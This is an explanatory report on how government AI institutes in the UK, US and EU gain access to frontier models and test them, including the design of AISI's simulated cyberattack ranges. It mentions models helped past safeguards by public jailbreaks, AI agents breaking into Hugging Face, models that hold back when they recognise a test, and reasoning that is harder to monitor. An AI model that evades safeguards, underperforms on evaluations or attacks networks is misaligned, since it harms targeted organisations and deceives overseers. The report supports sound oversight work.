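# Government AI institutes and standards centres: how they supply evidence for AI governance

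## What government AI institutes are and what evidence is missing

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test, measure or research advanced artificial intelligence and report what they learn to ministers, regulators, companies and the public. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, South Korea and the European Union also have bodies that do some or all of this work. Most of these bodies cannot regulate anyone, so their influence depends on the evidence they produce. They examine models, often before release, look for better ways to measure them, and turn the results into advice and technical standards. The two that have published the most are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards.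 The American centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026.

Suppose that a company has finished training a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and intends to put it on sale next month. The government can let the release go ahead, press the company for changes, warn banks and hospitals to patch their systems first, or try to stop it. To choose sensibly, officials need to know:

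- what the model can do at full stretch, including things the company does not advertise
- whether the measures that keep it from helping with a weapon or a break-in hold up against someone determined to get round them
- whether people who use it for harm get further than they would have got without it
- whether it is more dangerous than the models already on sale
- whether anyone outside the company has confirmed any of this.

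In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A committee of the UK Parliament afterwards asked ministers how confident they were that developers test their models robustly enough before deployment.

### Five gaps in the evidence

An evidence gap is a question that a governance decision depends on but that cannot be answered reliably from the available data. The release decision involves five such gaps.

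The most familiar gap concerns what models can do. Institutes measure this with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, tends to do or will do under pressure, but these tests quickly become too easy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test to date. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show that the product on sale could do the same to a real firm. AISI still described its findings as a lower limit on the models' abilities. A test that a model completes at the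 first attempt cannot show how much more the model could do.

Whether safeguards hold is a separate question. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training or filters, that should stop a model from helping with harm. In November 2024 the US institute published a test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its researchers got round the safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a model to drop its refusals, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). The model is old now, but the test shows why a developer's statement that its model refuses dangerous requests is weak evidence. Chemistry is a difficult case because a student and a poisoner can ask the same question. In October 2026 the company Scale published a benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISSI. It is meant to help government agencies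 judge the risk that a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Evidence is also missing on what happens in real use. The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks recently struck the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Tests on a simulated network cannot show how much the AI contributed to those attacks, or whether the attackers would have managed without it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they have. A 2024 RAND study, cited by Brookings, gave some evidence that the language models of that time helped unskilled people towards a biological or chemical weapon no more than the internet alone did, but the finding does not cover later models. Data on harm after release depend on somebody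 reporting it. In its letter, the parliamentary committee also asked what reporting requirements the UK has for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether ministers think they are adequate.

Results are also hard to compare. Two models can score differently because one is more capable, or because one company gave its model more computing time, better tools or training data that happened to contain the answers. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that developers run their own evaluations but share no standard approach to quality and consistency. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Developers cannot easily train their models on questions they have never seen. Common tests also allow comparisons that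 no single company could make credibly. The AI Security Institute gave the same kind of cyber tests to closed models and to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this lag to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

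The last gap is in who outside the developer can check a model, and better tests do not close it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Two months later the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. As the business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before the public sees them, and some of those models may never be released. Developers also decide for themselves how much danger to accept, and outsiders often cannot verify that they keep to their own limits. An outside check that waits for the release decision would come too late for models already in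 internal use, and might never happen.

### Why developers know most, and what a public body can add

A model's developer has evidence that outside testers often lack. It holds the weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data, the versions that existed before safety training and the records of what customers do with the product, and it can test any version at any time. An outside tester often gets the same access as a paying customer, through an interface that takes questions and returns answers. *AI Safety Institutes* distinguishes this "black-box" access from "white-box" access to the model's inner workings, and access before safety tuning from access after it. It argues that thorough evaluation may need more access than companies have volunteered. Developers have reasons to withhold information, since details of a model's abilities can be commercially sensitive and can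 matter to national security. Brookings adds that companies racing to build capable systems can put too little effort into protecting against real risks.

Even a well-connected institute relies on companies' data. The AI Security Institute letter drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, did the main part of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Inc. Russia, the institute acknowledged that many of these statistics rest on the developers' internal estimates.

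One advantage a public body can have over developers and private testers is security clearance. Certain evaluations, especially those touching national security, are open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information. A private laboratory can ask a model about a pathogen, but it may not know which part of the answer a weapons programme would find useful. AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a letter to Parliament on the institute's new remit by Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary (Kyle, 2025). The United States splits the work among agencies, with CAISSI leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence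 (CAISSI)*.

Government institutes can also offer neutrality. NIST sells no AI, and since 2017 it has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, ranking them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. Brookings uses this as the precedent for testing frontier models. It is a good precedent, although deciding whether a model is safe to release has no right answer to check against, unlike identifying a face in a photograph. Some analysts worry that institutes work so closely with industry that their impartiality suffers. Others worry about political influence, a concern that grew in October 2026 when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

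Governments are also supposed to provide continuity, because tracking a trend requires repeating the measurement for years. The American case shows that this continuity isn't guaranteed. In 2026 the US centre's director lost the job within days of starting, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

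Finally, a public body can bring rivals together. Companies also form their own industry groups, so Brookings probably goes too far when it claims that only a government agency has the power and authority to convene all the relevant parties. But an industry group cannot summon an intelligence agency or speak for the public. The consortium that the US institute set up in February 2024 grew to more than 280 organisations, including companies, universities and advocacy groups.

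Even a highly skilled institute has limits. Without legal powers, it cannot force a company to hand over a model or halt a release. It competes for staff with companies that pay far more. It can report that a model solved a given test, but how much risk a country should accept is a political judgement that scientists have no special standing to make.

### Testing institutes, standards bodies, measurement laboratories and regulators

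People often use "AI safety institute" loosely for four kinds of organisation. A testing institute examines particular systems and reports what it finds. A standards body, of which the International Organization for Standardization is the best known, produces agreed documents that set requirements, methods or terms. Companies follow these by choice unless a law relies on them. A national measurement laboratory supports both by making sure that a measurement means the same thing wherever someone takes it. NIST has done this for the United States since 1901 and keeps official time with atomic clocks, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It also calibrates instruments and supplies reference materials that other laboratories use to check their own work. A regulator applies the law, and can order a company to act and punish it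 for refusing.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the most widely used account of where the new bodies fit. It groups together the British, American and Japanese institutes, which were all technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Safety evaluations were central to their work, and IAPS identified three functions around them: research; standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that influence what industry and government do; and cooperation, meaning linking governments, companies and society. IAPS also reported that critics thought the institutes too narrow, at the expense of innovation or of fairness and bias, and feared they would duplicate existing standards bodies.

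*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is a memo from a small expert workshop at Oxford. It sets out what such institutes could do, whereas IAPS described what three of them were doing. Participants saw them as evaluators of models, developers of standards and coordinators of third parties, meaning the private and academic testers who might do much of the work. The memo leaves open how institutes should deal with regulators and with classified material. Both questions have since arisen in practice, and governments have answered them differently.

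Hardly any body fits a single type. CAISSI is a testing institute inside a measurement laboratory, and it also helps industry write voluntary standards. AISI is the closest to a pure testing institute, yet in its November 2026 letter it promised draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks, covering risk management, monitoring of frontier models and transparency about automated research. France gave the job jointly to a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory.

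The EU AI Office combines the most roles. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and can request information from developers and impose sanctions. It also draws up codes of practice and standards, and evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk". The Brussels think tank CFG argued in 2024 that this combination makes it something other than a safety institute. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* objects that the European Commission designed the office for enforcement and then gave it an institute's duties, and that a body which can punish companies may struggle to win their trust. CFG added that 104 days after launch the office still had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit, whereas the British body had published a progress report by day 81. It suggested leaving enforcement to the office and giving risk assessment to a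 new, more scientific institution.

The staffing comparison covers only a few months of 2024, so it proves little about the design. The argument about trust is more serious, but there is a good reply to it: the AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models, and an institute that depends on companies' goodwill loses its evidence when they stop cooperating. If the report about Anthropic's withheld model is right, even AISI has this weakness, although some companies had told CFG they preferred it because it did the best work.

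The table lists the main bodies. The European, Japanese, Singaporean and French entries and the British budget come from CFG and are as of 2024. The American budget is the figure ABC News reported in November 2026.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal powers over developers | Size or budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Autumn 2023 | Cabinet Office or science ministry (official pages differ) | None | £100 million initially; over 100 technical staff in October 2026 | Tests before and after release; research on safeguards, alignment and control |
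| US: CAISSI | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | None | $10 million a year | Unclassified national-security tests; assessments of foreign models; guidelines |
| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Can request information and impose sanctions | €46.5 million to set up | Enforcement; codes of practice; evaluation for systemic risk |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | No clear figure | Design of evaluations; research into possible standards |
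| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | June 2022 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None | S$50 million to set up | Testing; safe model design; ways to show where content came from |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | July 2024 | Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE | None | No clear figure | New tests; testing infrastructure; recurring evaluation campaigns |

It is unclear which department hosts Britain's AI Security Institute. GOV.UK places it in the Cabinet Office, but in October 2026 the institute's own website still named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Funding varies widely between countries. The American centre's annual budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, although most of the leading developers are American. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an institute in its 2024 budget. South Korea, India and Australia had announced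 little detail when CFG wrote, but have since set up or announced institutes.

### Founding and renaming

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the change on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*) and launched the institute a week later at the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the ministry kept responsibility for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). This meant that from the start the testers did not also have to promote the technology. The institute's mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity"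 from sudden advances in AI. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute on 1 November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network.

Both founding institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. Kyle renamed the British one the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that its work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Its work mostly stayed the same, still centred on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the possibility that models themselves could be dangerous, as well as people misusing them. But in his letter to Parliament, Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's agenda and left them to other programmes in his department. He also added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and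 child sexual abuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed.

The American mandate changed more. In February 2024 the institute's task was to research, guide and evaluate to "identify and mitigate AI safety risks". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented this as the core mission under a new name. Testing did continue, but NIST now also asks the centre to assess rival countries' systems and the state of international competition, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of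 American technology, and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. IAPS's description of a body with a clear safety mandate no longer fits it well, and a Chinese developer has some reason to doubt that it is a neutral judge. The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 was only a change of wording. It followed an order from President Trump that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one.

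## How institutes get access to models

Most government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The main exception is the European Commission, which has had enforceable legal powers to demand access since August 2026. Where access is voluntary, the developer also has a strong say in which version the testers see, how long they have and what they may publish. These terms determine which evidence gaps an institute can work on. For example, a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot find out how the company uses the model internally.

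### From agreement to published result

An access arrangement usually starts with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what each side intends to do, which normally creates no enforceable duty. The fullest official outline of these arrangements is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover joint research and the evaluation of models before and after release. The announcement omits practical terms, such as how much notice a company must give before a launch.

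The institute and the developer then agree on which version of the model the institute will test. A developer has several, from copies saved during training to the finished product with its filters. Developers "frequently" give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Companies often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and if they do so after the test, the released product differs somewhat from the version the institute tested.

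Testers usually use a private connection to reach the model, which stays on the developer's computers. This protects the weights from theft but can let the developer record every question. Recording does no harm in most tests, but it is a serious problem when the questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The American agreements therefore also support testing in classified environments, meaning premises and computers approved for secret material. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes.

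Governments also have to secure the models they are given access to. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such a model from people who might misuse it, its spokesperson gave no specifics, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported.

The testing window before a launch runs from when the developer has a version fit to test until release. If the window is short, testers have to rely on existing tests because they can't easily build new ones. They also can't easily repeat a test that gave a surprising result or give the model many attempts at a hard task, so a low score may reflect the lack of time more than the model's ability. Assessment after release, which the American agreements also cover, allows more time but comes too late to affect the launch.

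The institute tells the developer what it found, often before anyone outside government hears of it. For flaws in safeguards, this may be the most useful part of testing, because the company can fix them before customers get the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. But the company decides what to do about them, and NIST describes the product improvements that follow from its own agreements as voluntary.

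Publication is the step with the least settled rules. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece. Some secrecy is reasonable, both to protect trade secrets and because a full account of a successful jailbreak would show readers how to repeat it. But readers of a published result cannot tell what is missing. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to propose rules on what grounds a developer might have to delay or black out findings, and for how long. It also asked whether reports should say what the developer removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Requiring this would be a small burden on an honest developer, and it would tell readers how far to trust an incomplete report.

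### What each level of access reveals

A tester using the public interface sees what any customer sees. This is enough to check whether ordinary users can get dangerous help and whether known jailbreaks still work. But it is a poor way to measure the model's ability, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task. The developer may also run filters outside the model, change the model without notice, or suspend an account for repeated questions about nerve agents. The tester also has to wait until the product is on sale.

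Testing a version with reduced safeguards removes most of the ambiguity about whether a model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards block it. If this version completes a task that the public version refuses, only the safeguards are keeping users from that ability. Governments care about this because a criminal may find a jailbreak that the developer missed, and a thief who steals the weights can try to train the refusals away. Ideally, testers have both versions, so they can measure ability on one and the strength of the safeguards on the other. Testing only the version with reduced safeguards gives little information about the risk from the public version.

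Reasoning traces are the working notes that many models write before they answer. Developers often hide these notes from customers or show only a summary, partly to stop rivals from training on them. The notes help testers explain a score. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, may have been stuck with a broken tool, or may have recognised that it was being tested and held back, and its final answer can look the same in each case. But the notes are an incomplete guide to how a model reached its answer, and they may become a worse one. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

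No amount of prompting can show whether a test was in a model's training data, which staff use the unreleased model and for what, or how often the model has done something nobody asked for. That information is in the company's records. The European Commission is studying "embedded evaluation", in which outside experts get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission says this could include training data, logs of internal use, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. Of all the levels of access, this one reveals the most about the internal use that worried AISI in its November letter. It also depends heavily on trust, since outsiders may not know which documents to ask for.

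A tester who has a model's weights can retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safety training, study its internal activity while it works, and run experiments without the developer watching. The risk is that the weights could be stolen, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. As a compromise, the developer can keep the weights and run the institute's experiments on its own machines, but the testers must then trust the developer to run them as asked.

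Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the American centre had published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. Anyone with enough computing power could examine the same model files. Institutes can therefore look most closely at models that are some months behind the best closed ones.

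### The American and British agreements

The US institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five companies. The companies signed voluntarily, but they had other reasons to cooperate. The day before the three later agreements were announced, reports appeared that the White House was considering an order requiring government clearance of new models before release.

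By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, NIST said, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The agreements therefore produced real work, but it is unclear how much, because the total combines tests done before and after release and may count a brief check the same as a long study. Outsiders cannot assess the results that the centre doesn't publish. The arrangements also depend on the administration of the day, although a bill in Congress would establish the centre in law.

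Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give AISI early access to their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (August 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a research memorandum with AISI, under which it shares models, data and ideas for joint safety research, including work on monitoring how models reason. This access suits long studies of method better than checks before a launch. Australia has copied the voluntary approach for its own institute, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

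For a time, the British approach worked better than any other in Europe. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Britain's AISI tested the model directly. The European Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but did not get access, The Decoder reported in May.

### The interruption of British access in 2026

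AISI's access depended on the American government as well as on the companies. Earlier in 2026 it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed to American restrictions on some models and warned against relying on allies for critical technology. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked having access cut off "at the whim of its partners".

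In September AISI lacked access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Anthropic's announcement had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and The Indian Express reported that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. The Greek site Enikos, relaying a Politico account in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, reported that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

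On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted Politico. That policy seems inconsistent with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

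A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, again anonymously. OpenAI declined to comment, as did Anthropic when Politico asked. On the record, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, saying only that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but the other accounts identify only Mythos 5.1.

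The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed course after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan said publicly that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". This officially confirmed that testing was under way, but not that the restriction had ended, because Gemini is Google's model and the reported request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express pointed out. Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the newest models, but also that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards is better evidence of cooperation, at least by OpenAI.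 It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. Exactly 17 days passed between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, so they probably counted from one news story to the other. De Zoete had written his letter earlier in September, so AISI was already waiting for Mythos 5.1 when the 17 days began. No named official of either government appears to have confirmed the request, the reason for it or the date it ended.

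### The EU's power to evaluate models

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has a legal right of access to general-purpose models, under the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets it require documents and other information from providers. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when the documents don't settle whether a company is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

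The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can also demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. These overlap heavily with the risks AISI tests for.

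So far the Commission has asked for documents. It sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, who represents some of the companies that the Act covers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU.

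The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. In an open letter that Uuk reported on 24 November, three campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the remaining powers, "from evaluations to market removal and fines". This request suggests that the groups knew of no evaluation that had begun. Three days later the Commission issued its call for advice on embedded evaluations, for a workshop in January 2027.

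The slow start has ordinary causes. The Act puts documents before evaluations, and a legal right to examine a model is of little use without people who know how to do it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has now appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The campaigners' letter still asked the EU to build up its capacity to check what companies tell it.

The Act's duties also have a geographical limit, since they fall on companies that put models on the EU market. They may not cover a model that its developer keeps in-house or that only American organisations can use, and Mythos 5.1 would have been a difficult case.

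### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access is quick to arrange and easy to change. A formal EU request for information has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company must provide, set a deadline and warn of fines. NIST, by contrast, says its agreements have the flexibility to respond rapidly as AI advances. Supporters also expect companies to be more candid when access is voluntary. A company's engineers may tell visiting scientists where they think a model is weak, but they will probably consult a lawyer first if the visitors can fine the company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues on these grounds that AISI should not become a regulator, since this would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

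The contrast over Mythos Preview is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. When AISI tested the model and the Commission could not, the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun. Both bodies were asking for voluntary access, and Anthropic gave it to the one with more experience of testing. The episode shows the value of expertise and good relations, but compulsion cannot be fairly tested until the Commission orders an evaluation.

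The arguments for mandatory access are reliability and equal treatment. Under a voluntary system, the developer that most needs checking can decline, while its more careful competitors take on the burden of being tested. The results then cover only the developers that cooperate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that AISI's approach did not give adequate assurance and that new statutory powers should replace voluntary access.

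Dependence on goodwill may also affect what an institute is willing to say. An institute that needs access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this, but its confidentiality rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

The September interruption is an awkward example for supporters of both voluntary access and legal compulsion. It showed that goodwill can disappear suddenly, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. But compulsion works well against a reluctant company and poorly against a reluctant superpower, and the reported obstacle here was the White House. A British law would have left Anthropic facing opposite demands from two governments, and it could have escaped the British one by keeping the model off the British market. The Business,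 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. The EU can threaten companies with the loss of a larger market, but it would face the same difficulty.

The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when public and company assessments differ. It recommended a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.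 Companies would probably be less candid with AISI than they are now, because they would know that what they show it might reach the regulator. But this arrangement would damage the relationship less than giving AISI the power to punish companies.

The UK government has been slow to legislate. Before AISI changed its name in 2025, ministers promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and said they would put the institute on a statutory footing. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* said this footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute could protect the institute's existence and independence without giving it any right of access to models.

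In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it seemed a better way to secure testing before release. The next month the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a comprehensive bill and a single AI regulator, noting that existing regulators cannot test systems before release. Ministers rejected a separate proposal for an emergency power to shut down a rogue model, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", but officials said they were exploring narrower measures (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue*, 2026). In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In November the business committee called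 for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Britain still had no law at that point giving anyone a right of access to a frontier model for safety testing.

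## How capability tests are run and what they found

In a capability test, testers are trying to find out the most a model can do, so they want it to succeed. AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", is the best public example, because AISI has described its design, tested many models on it and reported failures as well as successes.

### The Last Ones, from harm to judgement

The design starts from a harm that officials worry about, in this case an intruder who already has access to a company's network and wants to take over all of it. The test does not cover how the intruder got in.

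The designers then identify the skills the attack requires. Some are narrow, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI tests these with 96 self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest typically require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. In "capture-the-flag" tasks, the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

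A real attacker also has to combine these skills over many hours without losing track of the plan. To test that, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections, with its own services and weaknesses. The full attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. The designers planted the weaknesses in sequence, so there is always a route to the end.

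To give the result a human scale, AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. It did not time experts on this, and even for the shorter tasks it timed them on only a little over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Human time is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find difficult.

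The next step is elicitation, in which testers give a model the prompts, tools and computing time it needs to show its full ability. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it explicitly told the model to carry out the attack and gave it access to the network. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Testers also need a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and use other tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

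The size of the budget can greatly change the result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tests, with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the limit from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by almost 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming jobs, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. All ten models that took the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A model may therefore score low only because it ran out of budget. Newer models tend to gain the most from a larger budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can also hide progress between generations.

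Models do not act the same way every time, so AISI ran The Last Ones ten times with each of the leading models. Ten is a small sample, so a gap of two or three completed runs between models could be chance.

AISI scores each run by the number of steps the model completes, and also reports how many runs reach the end. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in three of its ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

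Finally, the institute writes a judgement explaining what the results mean. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access to the network. It would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the test range had no active defenders or defensive software and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

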